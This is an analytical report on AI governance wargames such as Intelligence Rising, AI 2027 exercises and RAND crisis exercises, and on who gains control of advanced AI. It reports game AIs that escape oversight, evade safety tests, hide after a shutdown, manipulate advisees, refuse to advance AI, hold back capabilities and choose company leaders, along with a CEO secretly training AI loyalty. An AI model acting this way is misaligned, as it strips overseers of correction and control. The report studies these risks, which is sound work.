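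In a later interview for Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". In the 43 games, the United States held an election every two turns, which represented four years. The facilitator decided it by rolling dice after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. A president who gained authority over an AI company could therefore lose it to a successor before the company reached RTAI. It isn't clear from his comment how often this happened.

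The most public of the later games was filmed. By April 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay had run two of three planned "high-stakes" games with an AI consultancy and had promised the film company Nice Light up to £200,000 for a documentary. Cineuropa's page on *Intelligence Rising* (2026) lists Nice Light as the production company of a film with the game's name, which premiered at the CPH:DOX festival in March 2026. The players included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the retired American general Stanley McChrystal. SXSW London's programme (2026) credits the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner with designing the wargame, so its rules may differ from those of the 43 games.

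In a 2026 review for *El Hype*, Elena Rubashevska describes European players who expressed concern but seldom acted decisively, and American players who spoke up for democracy and equality while creating profitable conditions for increasingly powerful corporations. Similarly, governments in the 43 games tended to fall behind the companies they were supposed to govern. Rubashevska notes that the players knew they were being filmed, and she doesn't report who was in control when the game ended.

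## Which moves gave players more control in Intelligence Rising?

Players in Intelligence Rising usually gained control gradually. A company that hired researchers in the first round had more research capacity in every later round, which could help it resist a government takeover by the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the moves that recurred in the 43 games and some of their effects. They didn't measure how much each move improved a team's chances of winning, and their frequency estimates are again impressions.

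### Gathering researchers, data and compute

In most of these games, a single score for research capacity covered researchers, data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), so teams could raise it in many ways. Alphabet might open research hubs in Europe and Africa, while Tencent might recruit through its popular video games. Governments helped by issuing visas to AI researchers or investing in chip factories. The facilitator treated each of these as a policy action and decided how much capacity it added.

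Poaching researchers from a competitor increases a company's lead more than recruiting them elsewhere. If Alphabet and Tencent each have four units of capacity, Alphabet leads by one after recruiting a unit from a university, but by two after taking one from Tencent. Companies often did both, and they favoured research projects that would bring in more capacity.

The facilitators say players focused "a lot" on these resources. When all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. This tended to shift control from governments to companies, which already had the advantage in research. Compute became highly contentious in most games, and the designers added separate rules for it at one participant's request.

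### Promising safety and researching in secret

A company can use its public action to sign a safety pledge while keeping its research allocation secret. In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. Other teams may not find out unless they successfully spy on Microsoft.

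Players were deceptive in most games, often publicly criticising others for things they were secretly doing themselves. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Successful secret research gives a company more control and its government less, because officials can't regulate a project they don't know about.

Companies also spent a lot of time persuading both governments, including the rival country's, that AI safety was important. Some players no doubt meant it, but if a government paid for safety research, their company could also save money and keep its own researchers working on more powerful AI. Companies trying to reach RTAI often put off safety until the end of the game, then hurriedly assigned researchers to whatever safety technologies were still missing.

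Cyber power can affect whether a project stays secret. The facilitator of the online game that China won later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept its AGI research secret because it had more cyber power than the American government, but that dice should have decided whether it did.

### Stealing AI and building cyber power

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Governments did more of the spying, but companies did it too. Teams usually stole by hacking, and the result depended on a dice roll. Some used older methods. In one example, the Chinese team bribed Chinese nationals working at Western AI companies to hand over secrets.

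A lab is likely to lose its secrets eventually if a rival keeps trying to steal them. If a rival makes one attempt in each of five rounds, and the facilitator gives each attempt a one in three chance, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. A theft in the last round is especially useful because the thief gets the most advanced research and the victim has no later round to respond.

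The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. The research leaders could use an action to pool their cyber power for defence, but an attack could still succeed with a good dice roll. Teams that had been ahead all game were often shocked to lose their lead because they hadn't secured their systems.

Stealing an AI system gives the thief more control but can leave control less concentrated overall. If China copies Alphabet's system and nobody intervenes, both blocs can attempt to deploy RTAI. To gain sole control, China also has to stop Alphabet from using the original, perhaps by sabotaging its research.

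Another advantage of cyber power was that teams could often build it through secret actions, whereas they inevitably built up their armies in public. The person playing China in the online game later said that diplomacy had helped distract the Americans from checking on China's growing cyber power. The facilitators found that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up an army, and that many players considered hacking less of a violation than military force.

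A government that takes over a domestic company can also gain power over other countries. In one of the facilitators' examples, China nationalises the technology company Baidu and gains enough cyber power to have a decisive lead over everyone else.

### Seizing or blockading Taiwan's chip plants

In around a third of the most recent games, competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan and take over the factories of TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. In other cases, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games they count as recent.

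China's player makes either move by spending hard power. If the move succeeds, the facilitator reduces the research capacity of the American companies, which can then buy only chips made elsewhere. If Alphabet drops from five units of research capacity to three, and the facilitator rolls one die per unit, its chance of completing a research project that round falls from 87 to 70 per cent. Alphabet can still reach RTAI, but China has more time to catch up.

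Seizing Taiwan adds to China's own compute only if China can get the chip factories running again. A blockade slows the American companies but doesn't give China the factories, and it can provoke an American response that lowers global stability. The facilitators therefore describe Taiwan as important but usually not a "game changer".

The facilitators also assumed that TSMC would be producing chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. They thought a later start would make the loss of Taiwan more damaging than they had modelled.

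### Forming national blocs

Governments and companies from the same country usually ended up on the same side. The American government's players spent the early rounds trying to persuade the American companies to join forces or agree on a strategy. A government and a company that plan everything together have four policy actions per round between them, as well as the company's researchers. They can use two actions to raise their cyber power, one to recruit, and one to deal with a crisis.

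By the middle of the game, blocs often set up joint organisations, such as an American industry group for safety research or a partnership to develop more capable AI. The facilitator could create a new team for such an organisation or merge existing teams. A merger can concentrate control, because players who could previously refuse to help one another may now have to agree on one set of moves.

These alliances could cross national borders. In earlier games, Avin and colleagues also saw stable alliances between governments and between the heads of AI labs. Two lab heads who cooperate could limit what their governments and chief executives can do, though the paper gives no example of this.

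### The Chinese and American routes

Both countries could bring AI companies closer to the state, but their governments usually ended up with different amounts of control.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship early in the game | Government and company players often plan together | Government tries to persuade companies to cooperate |
| Usual arrangement late in the game | Nationalisation, sometimes only making existing control official | Public-private partnership |
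| What the company gets | Little need for the state to bargain | Money, favourable regulation or protection |
| Who decides whether to deploy RTAI | State and company acting as one | Often the company |
| Common source of trouble | Conflict with the other bloc | Companies deceiving the government; changes of president |

Chinese companies typically did what the state asked, so a formal takeover met little resistance. The Chinese team was also more consistent than the American one. Its players often assigned researchers to safety, or had Tencent do so, and approached American companies about safety.

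Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, was the most effective way to coordinate the development of safe RTAI. They give it much of the credit for China's greater success at home. Nationalisation makes safety work easier to enforce, but it also leaves no independent company that could refuse an order from the state. If the system turns out to be safe, a small group of Chinese leaders might control it completely.

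The American government usually had to offer something in return for cooperation. In quite a few games, large technology companies agreed, sometimes in secret, to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Others refused after an argument within the team. A successful deal gives the government more military power but also makes it more dependent on the company that built the weapons.

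Partnerships took several forms, including one in which the government bought a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. But the companies in such partnerships often still decided whether to deploy RTAI. The government could threaten to withdraw its military protection, but then China might attack a company the United States depended on for its own RTAI.

Elections made it harder for the United States to keep a bargain or a long-term plan. Some American teams used all their actions in the round before an election to help their party win. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the facilitators usually saw more disruption because other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements. The extent of the disruption depended on how players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching quickly from one party's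 president to the other's. The pattern may therefore partly reflect players' ideas about Republicans.

### Why companies could resist Washington late in the game

American attempts at complete nationalisation typically came late, when the companies were hardest to control. By then, a company could have as much money to spend on AI research as the government, or more, and it had also built up soft power.

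Soft power could directly affect whether a takeover succeeded. Some facilitators required an "opposed" roll, in which the company used its soft power to challenge the government in court. The exact procedure varied, but suppose each side rolls one die for every point of soft power and the government needs more successes than the company. A government with four points would beat a company with two points 55 per cent of the time. Its chance would fall to 35 per cent against a company with four points and 22 per cent against a company with six.

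The American team could also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private industry in the interests of national defence, but it hardly ever did. The facilitators treated the Act as a way to take control of companies critical to national security. They think companies avoided takeover because they had become so rich and influential. They recommend that real governments work out their options for nationalisation early, with ample safeguards, rather than improvise them in an emergency.

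Military force was another possible move. One of the two American players in the online game realised afterwards that they could have tried to send troops into Alphabet when it broke its promise. The player had about two minutes to respond and didn't think of it in time. The facilitator might also have ruled the move illegal.

### From recruitment to a few people deciding everything

The following six-round example is a composite of moves that the facilitators describe as recurring. They didn't publish how many games followed the whole sequence. At two years per round, the example would cover 12 years, within the 10 to 14 that CSER says games frequently span.

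In the first round, Alphabet and Tencent recruit researchers, the American government worries about data privacy and disinformation, and China secretly invests in cyber power. In the second round, Alphabet's new products earn money and influence but also cause problems that the government has to deal with. The American team is also thinking about the coming election.

Alphabet agrees to a joint safety organisation in the third round, which reassures the government, but keeps its most ambitious research secret. China and Tencent are now choosing their actions together, so China doesn't have to worry much about what Tencent is hiding.

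By the end of the fourth round, global stability has fallen from 7 to 3 out of 10, mostly because nobody has dealt with the harms from earlier AI or the damage from hostile moves between the United States and China. China learns through espionage that Alphabet is well ahead. In the fifth round, the United States tries to nationalise Alphabet but can't get the plan through Congress, so it settles for a partnership. China takes over Tencent much more easily.

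In the final round, Alphabet is about to finish RTAI and China steals its research. Both blocs now have a chance to deploy a system, and they negotiate under a time limit. If they can't agree, the Chinese players decide together what their bloc will do. Alphabet's players decide for the American side, although the government can still defend the company or try to stop it by force.

Each team has two or three players, so perhaps seven people make the two decisions that matter most. Voters, legislators, other countries and the companies' employees affect the result only if the facilitator brings them in or a player takes account of them. Several earlier moves, including recruiting researchers and protecting Alphabet from China, looked reasonable at the time, but together they left few people able to object.

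### The decision to deploy

No team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators offered the choice in almost all games. This is surprising because many of the players knew a lot about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen more than half were training to do so. Players had often argued for safety earlier, while playing company heads. But some of their companies had also cut corners, and by the time players could deploy RTAI, they were usually worried about a rival.

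Players can have an incentive to deploy even when waiting would make their system much safer. Suppose a team's system is 60 per cent likely to be safe now and would be 90 per cent likely to be safe after another round, but a rival might deploy a safe system first. A player who cares only about winning should wait only if the chance of the rival doing so is below one in three. A player who thinks a rival's victory is half as good as their own should wait unless that chance is above 75 per cent. If the rival's system might be unsafe, waiting becomes less attractive to the second player as well.

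Some of the pressure to deploy came from the game's format. When a session has only one round left, a team that waits may not get another chance to deploy. A real company would not have that time limit, though it might face a similar deadline if it expected a competitor to launch next month.

The finding is stronger than most of the facilitators' general impressions because they would probably have remembered even one team that stopped at the last moment. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many teams reached this decision or how unsafe their systems appeared to be. Ten teams going ahead with a 95 per cent chance of safety would be less alarming than ten with a 50 per cent chance.

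Players were also reluctant to slow down before they reached RTAI. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all of the early structured games, players kept putting all the resources they could into developing more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved risky.

In the online game, Alphabet's player tried for transformative AI, arguing that if someone was going to do it, Alphabet was the best choice because it had the most researchers and had done the most safety work. One of the American players who backed the attempt later wrote that they should have realised sooner that another team winning was better than everyone losing.

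## Who ended up in control in exercises based on AI 2027?

AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times but hasn't published a count of how the games ended, so there are no figures for how often people or an AI seized power. The available evidence is a short summary from the organisers and a few players' accounts of single games. In some of these games, an AI had much more influence over the outcome than any company chief or president.

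### The forecast and its committee ending

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. By early 2026 its AI has sped up the company's progress on algorithms by 50 per cent, and by January 2027 a newer AI can triple the pace. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The authors later said that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

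In AI 2027, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its leader starts to nationalise Chinese AI research in mid-2026, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by one company. This is well under way by April 2027, when the original exercise begins. A count of takeovers in these games would have to exclude China's, because it was written into the scenario before play began.

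AI 2027 drew on about 25 exercises. AI Futures Project elsewhere mentions "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, which is compatible because 25 games of 8 to 14 players would have 200 to 350 seats. The scenario also drew on trends in computing, comments from over 100 people and its authors' own experience of OpenAI, so an event in the story isn't a record of what happened in a game.

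AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned AIs escape all human control. In the "slowdown" ending, the American government partly nationalises AI development in time. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a power that American teams in Intelligence Rising hardly ever used, to effectively shut down OpenBrain's American rivals and give OpenBrain their compute. A small oversight committee that includes OpenBrain's chief executive ends up in charge.

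AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls the committee's control in the slowdown ending an "extreme consolidation of power" and a less-than-desirable part of that ending. The members can check one another, but nobody outside the committee can stop it, so it counts as concentrated control. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown was added to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. Since the committee is part of a written story, it isn't evidence of how often players concentrate power.

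### What the organisers report

The organisers say that every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. In some games, governments let power pass to the leading company. Whether the AI follows human intentions or is misaligned also varies between games.

These descriptions overlap. If an inattentive government let a company take charge and the company's misaligned AI then overpowered everyone, the game would be an example of both a government ceding power and a misaligned AI, but only the AI would be in control at the end. Without a record of each ending, readers can't use the organisers' summary to separate human power grabs from AI takeovers.

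Privacy can explain some of the gaps. At least one of the games took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who took part. The rule would still allow the organisers to publish a tally of endings.

The table summarises five games that players or organisers have described.

| Game | Starting assumption | Decisive event | Control at the end |
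|---|---|---|---|
| American-led pause | The US government is unusually cautious and capable | Countries agree to stop developing more advanced AI | Humans, though it is unclear which |
| Cautious China | The Chinese government is unusually cautious and capable | China fails to secure a pause | AIs |
| Shutdown in Washington | An AI openly goes rogue | Governments unplug the servers too late | Players expected the rogue AI to prevail |
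| AI withholding research | The AI shares human values but distrusts its leaders | The AI refuses to make AI more capable | Unclear |
| Animal advocacy in Warsaw | AI develops quickly amid political tension | A pause collapses | Divided between the United States and China |

Five games out of more than 30 is a small sample, and they weren't picked at random. Players are probably more likely to write about a game with a surprising ending. The Warsaw game was another organisation's adaptation, not one of the project's own runs.

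### The pause that kept humans in control

In the first game, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

The set-up resembled "Plan A", the policy programme in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Sharing research and letting rivals catch up would make it harder for one company or state to gain sole control.

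The game gives weaker evidence about how humans would share power. A pause can stop an AI takeover but leave most of the authority with the country that enforces the pause. It isn't clear how much influence China, Europe or the AI companies had by the end. *AI 2040* also drew on tabletop exercises, so a successful game with a similar plan isn't an independent test of the plan.

The American team had a strong bargaining position because the United States would probably win the race without a deal, as long as the AI stayed under control. China would probably lose either way, so it was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

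Which deals the American President should accept depends heavily on how likely the President thinks AI takeover is. Suppose a race would end in either American victory or AI takeover, each government cares only about its own share of the future, and a pause would certainly hold. If the President puts the chance of AI takeover at 40 per cent, racing gives the United States an expected 60 per cent of the future, so the President should accept any deal that gives the country more than that. If the President puts the chance at only 5 per cent, the country should hold out for more than 95 per cent.

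China has the same reason to accept in both cases, because it gets nothing from a race. Whether there is room for a deal depends almost entirely on how dangerous the American side thinks the race is. In the game, the organisers assumed a President who took the danger seriously, so we can't tell from the successful pause whether a less worried President would agree to one.

### A cautious China and persuasive AIs

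In another game, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one instead, and this time the AIs won easily. The Chinese government considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players, including the AI labs, the AI safety community and Europe, acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act.

China tried to promote a pause but had little to offer the leading country. It could make its own AI safer and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, but neither would help if the United States and the leading lab didn't care about the risk of AI takeover.

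The players also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. One organiser thought China could have played more aggressively by pushing for a deal early, and wanted to try the scenario again. So the outcome may be partly due to one group of players being too timid.

The two games differed in their players and decisions as well as in which country was cautious, so they don't isolate the effect of that change. The AI player also drew the AI's goals from a range that included good values, bad values and mixtures of both. A luckier draw might have saved the humans in "Optimal China" even without a pause.

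The AI in this game sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed its power-seeking because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It could then gain influence without breaking any rule the tests covered.

Much of that influence came from persuasion. Once the AIs were capable enough, everyone with an important role needed an AI adviser to keep up with the others. The advisers used disagreements between the humans to advance their own goals. They could also persuade people to change the "spec", the document that sets out how an AI should behave. An AI that had obeyed the original spec could become dangerous because the people it advised had rewritten the spec to match its values.

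Here the AI gains control gradually rather than through a sudden revolt. The President, the chief executive and the safety team could all keep their jobs and sign every decision while the AI increasingly determined what they signed. A scorekeeper looking for a battle or a refused order might record that humans were in control long after their control had become a formality.

One participant was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. No human player can argue like a superhuman AI, so the facilitator and the other players have to decide how persuasive it is. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had played an AI Futures Project wargame was frustrated that creative strategies depended on the game master's on-the-spot rulings.

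The exercises could also understate an AI's ability to take control. Adler, who played a misaligned AI, thought a real superintelligence would plan better than a human player. A player may give the AI too much influence over people while overlooking better ways for it to gain power.

### Who controlled the computers and the instructions

During the "Optimal China" game, a power struggle broke out inside an American AI lab. The outcome depended partly on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before anyone gives it a task.

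These instructions mattered because one of the AIs' goals was to follow their spec. The players used OpenAI's real spec as a reference. To the extent that an AI wanted to follow its spec, it put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. Whoever wrote the prompt could therefore direct the AI as long as the orders didn't conflict with those principles.

A job title might not be enough to control an AI. For example, a lab's board could dismiss its chief executive while the chief executive's allies still run the data centre. If the prompt tells the AI to take orders from the chief executive, the dismissal changes nothing until somebody else gains access to the machines. If the board has that access, it can rewrite the prompt in a few minutes and redirect every copy of the AI that uses it.

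Controlling the prompt still gave only limited control over the AI. The same underlying AI could have different instructions in different places, and the AI player often had these versions conflict. An AI with goals of its own might also obey its instructions only while doing so was useful.

A few large groups of AIs dominated the game. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions and worked together towards the company's goals. They made up about 20 per cent of all the AIs in the world at the start and just over 50 per cent at one point. Another participant estimated that the top five AI factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

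The participant gave this estimate in reply to a critic, who had argued that a realistic future would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals because companies and users would give them different instructions. The participant agreed that many such AIs existed in the game but thought the small ones could do little more than cause trouble and issue warnings.

The 90 per cent figure is a rough judgement about one game, and it doesn't show how evenly the five factions shared power. One faction with 50 per cent would have more power than the other four combined if they had 10 per cent each, but if all five had 18 per cent, none could dominate without allies. The figure also doesn't show how many humans were in control, because several factions could answer to the same government, or to nobody.

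In one phase, the lab kept its best model to itself, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public could use the most advanced AIs. Public access didn't change the outcome much, although the participant thought it could have if there had been a pause.

Missiles changed the distribution of compute more abruptly. Non-nuclear strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's stock of chips, which made Taiwan even more important because its monthly output was now a larger share of what remained. If the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan produces 3 a month, a month's output adds 3 per cent. If missiles destroy 80 units, the same output adds 15 per cent. An attack meant to stop one side from dominating can therefore give a large advantage to whoever controls the chip factories afterwards.

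### The shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, D.C., that tested whether governments could regain control after a clear warning. The players were well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. When the AI openly went rogue, they unplugged all the servers internationally.

They took a few months to shut everything down properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, most players agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

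When the players stopped, humans still ran the governments and had switched off the data centres. This takeover is the group's forecast of what would have happened next, which is weaker evidence than an ending the players had reached under the rules.

The shutdown had also removed every other AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The players could instead have kept some trusted AIs running and used them to find the rogue one. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if people can reliably align AI, aligned AIs should be able to fight for control as effectively as rogue ones, so the side with more resources should usually win. But the players would then have had to give a lot of power to AIs they didn't fully understand.

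In the American-led game, a pause was enough to keep humans in control. The shutdown in Washington was at least as drastic, but it came after a dangerous AI existed and had time to escape. With one game of each kind, we can't tell how much the timing mattered compared with the players' choices or the facilitators' assumptions about what a hidden AI could do.

### AIs that refused to improve AI

In another AI 2027 game, the Trump administration took over the leading American company. The company's AI wanted humanity to flourish, as its spec required, but didn't trust the new leadership to share that goal. It refused to help make AI more capable until the labs put people it trusted in power. The United States was still racing China, so the AI offered to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

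The administration had nationalised or nearly nationalised the company, but the company's most important researcher was an AI with its own view of who should be in charge. The AI refused to cooperate, so the government couldn't use the takeover to gain control over more advanced AI.

The refusal was only partly a victory for shared power, because an AI that decides who may lead a company has a great deal of power itself, even if it uses that power well. It isn't clear whether the administration gave in, but if it did, the AI in effect chose the leaders of the most important American AI project.

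The player who described the game didn't think it was realistic. The group had started with an optimistic mix of values for the AI, in which it mostly followed its spec but sometimes cheated to score well on its current task. A real government might also be able to retrain the AI or switch to a competitor's.

Participants have described two other refusals, though these may come from different versions of the exercise. In one, a Western AI had good values, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to get it to show what it could do, it announced that it was holding back, which horrified them because they took it as a sign of misalignment. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

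In the other game, all the AIs were misaligned. Like cautious human developers, they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. An AI that wants to keep its own goals has a reason not to create a more powerful successor with different ones.

This kind of restraint may be unreliable for several reasons. An AI might expect a rival company's AI to build the successor anyway, and so see no point in refusing. Its developers might accidentally train it to be overconfident that current safety methods will work on the next system. If an AI slightly more capable than humans could solve the alignment problem, it would have much less to fear from building a successor. Also, in all three games, a human player decided to hold back, and may have been more cautious than a real AI would be.

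### The animal advocates' game in Warsaw

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI 2027 exercise to ask what fast AI progress would mean for animals. It first ran the original exercise unchanged, then tried a new scenario about animals, which it revised for a game in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. Their roles included governments, AI labs, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media.

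The game began in January 2029, with Vance as president. China was promoting an AI system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the players learned that American labs had developed AGI.

The American government gained power at home through direct orders. In the first round it banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and this froze the country's alternative protein industry. It later removed or suspended the tax-exempt status of some non-profit groups, partly because the meat industry had lobbied for it. Major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. These organisations then depended heavily on a coalition they had formed earlier with welfare groups.

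Vegan staff at a major AI company briefly limited its power by going on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until AGI arrived and AI could do their jobs, when the government ordered the company to fire them. This is a small example of the danger Forethought describes, in which AI replaces people who might refuse to cooperate.

Money from the AI industry didn't give the advocates lasting influence either. Some sympathetic lab employees became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But the government could still freeze the organisations that received the money, and the advocates had no time to build public support between crises. One donor tried to assassinate the President, and parts of the media and the public then treated the attacker as an anti-hero.

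Neither the United States nor China gained control internationally. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports, while China increased its own production and made a deal with the European Union for chip components. The two countries agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China stockpiled food, other countries joined blocs, and by the last round a world war looked likely.

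Sentient Futures doesn't say whether the American government or the companies would have decided how to use the AGI in that war. The government could clearly order a company to dismiss staff, but that is a much smaller power than commanding the company's most advanced AI.

All of Sentient Futures' runs ended with escalation between the United States and China. This result is more definite than most of the available evidence, but it comes from only a few games with the same organisers. Sentient Futures also describes its starting forecast as amateur and warns that the game depended on how well participants could imagine their characters' views. Animal advocates may know more about how a campaign group would respond to a ban than about what would lead the Chinese government to keep or abandon a treaty.

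### How likely is a takeover by a chief executive?

None of the five games in the table is known to have ended with a company's chief executive in sole control. The AI Futures Project team still considers this a serious possibility. Its members' guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent for a chief executive using AI to become dictator of the world, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. They think the probability is higher if it includes a small group seizing power together.

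These are personal judgements, and AI Futures Project doesn't present them as the share of games that ended this way. They are also conditional, so someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AI takeover would have to halve them, giving an overall probability of 1 to 10 per cent.

The guesses accompany a story that Alex Kastner wrote for the project in October 2025. In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive secretly has the company's AI trained in August 2027 to be loyal to him. The government then sets up an oversight committee much like the one in the slowdown ending and takes away his special access. The committee members vote on company decisions and believe they share control, but each new AI passes the hidden loyalty on to the next.

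Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, and that one company has a commanding lead. If several companies stayed nearly level, a chief executive would find it harder to act against the government and the rest of society. The story also shows why recording "committee in charge" at the end of a game might not settle who had control, because the facilitator would need to know whom the AI obeyed.

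A separate set of estimates attributes less of the overall risk to company leaders. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only an AI company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

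That reasoning depends on governments paying attention, and AI Futures Project reports that in some of its games they didn't. Nobody has published how many games that was, and there are too few detailed accounts to settle the matter. If three games avoided an AI takeover and each had a 20 per cent chance (the top of the team's range) of ending with a chief executive as dictator, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that none of them ended that way. With 30 such games, that chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

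## How much control did government players take in crisis exercises?

Government players in RAND's Day After AGI exercises could only advise a President whom nobody played, so they took no control during play. Their advice shows which powers they wanted. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, all four groups wanted to shut down machines that a rogue AI might be using. But Smith and colleagues don't record any group asking to nationalise an AI company, merge rival AI projects or take command of the country's compute.

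That absence is only moderate evidence. RAND's notetakers recorded issues and the capabilities participants wanted, rather than votes on each option, so a takeover suggested by one participant and not pursued by the others might be missing from the report.

RAND's reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and economic disruption cover 46 of the hundreds of runs it has held. In October 2025, Girven said RAND would later report on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise.

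### Switching off machines and data centres

The cyberattack in Robot Insurgency hits robots, drones, driverless vehicles and the control systems of water and power supplies. A week later, the AI agents behind the attack have begun taking over factories. The table shows how many of the four groups raised the points most relevant to control.

| What participants wanted or discussed | Groups out of four |
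|---|---|
| Shutting down machines that the attack might have infected | 4 |
| Doubts about whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown | 4 |
| Attacking the rogue AI | 4 |
| International cooperation, including with China | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
| Civil rights and security concerns about shutdown switches | 2 |
| Communications that the AI couldn't compromise | 1 |

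All four groups wanted a shutdown, which is a fairly strong result for such a small sample. If only half of all possible groups would want one, the chance of four in a row doing so would be 6 per cent. But the scenario offered a shutdown as an option, which may have prompted some groups.

The groups also had very different mixes of participants. Eleven of the 17 current and former officials were in the fourth exercise, which had no analysts. The other three exercises had six officials among 39 participants, and one of them had a single official alongside 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Most of the results therefore show how analysts think officials should act. The officials' group agreed with the others, at least on the points that all four groups raised.

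The groups mostly wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything at once. To do that, the government would need to know which machines were in use around the country and which were most dangerous, and have a way to reach the companies that make and run them. Participants suggested shutdown switches and manual backups. Some thought the switches would have to be physically built into the machines, presumably because an AI that had taken over a robot's software could disable a software switch.

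Such switches would stay in place after the crisis. A government that could stop any delivery robot or driverless car in an emergency could also use its switch against a company that had annoyed the President, or to keep people away from a protest. In two exercises, participants' discussions of what the government could have done before the attack led to the concerns about civil rights. Smith and colleagues don't say what limits the participants wanted, such as requiring a court order before using a switch.

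Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Of these, isolating data centres comes closest to taking control of computing power. The government would decide that a company's data centre had to go offline, but it wouldn't gain a more powerful AI.

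Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it, though they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. A pulse would also destroy machines unrelated to the AI, including many needed for the recovery.

In the Viral Uplift exercises, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that participants' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people and states that might misuse them.

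Both approaches increase government power, but over different people. Restricting models affects AI companies and all their users, including scientists working on vaccines. Targeting dangerous groups leaves the companies freer but requires more intelligence work, which participants also wanted. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, such as testing sewage for new viruses. This could save many lives without giving the government any authority over AI.

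### Supporting AI companies and depending on them

In Two Moonshots, the leading American company asks the government for help, so participants don't have to force it to cooperate. Predd and colleagues found that participants often called for capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up AI companies' progress. Participants also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

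By itself, this kind of help makes the company more powerful. The government gains control only if it attaches conditions, such as requiring a say over who may use the AGI in return for money and electricity. Participants did stress the need for a framework for engagement between the government and AI companies. That phrase could describe anything from a monthly meeting to a partnership in which the President can veto a launch, so it shouldn't count as support for nationalisation.

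Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge whether the company had really reached AGI. A company asking for public money has reason to exaggerate, and officials who can't test the system have to take its word. Girven lists credible technical verification among the common themes of the six runs.

The Robot Insurgency groups wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but many participants pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a rapid partnership with the AI labs. The government would also need information from whoever owned the affected networks. It would be relying on companies' help when it might also have to order some of them to shut down their products.

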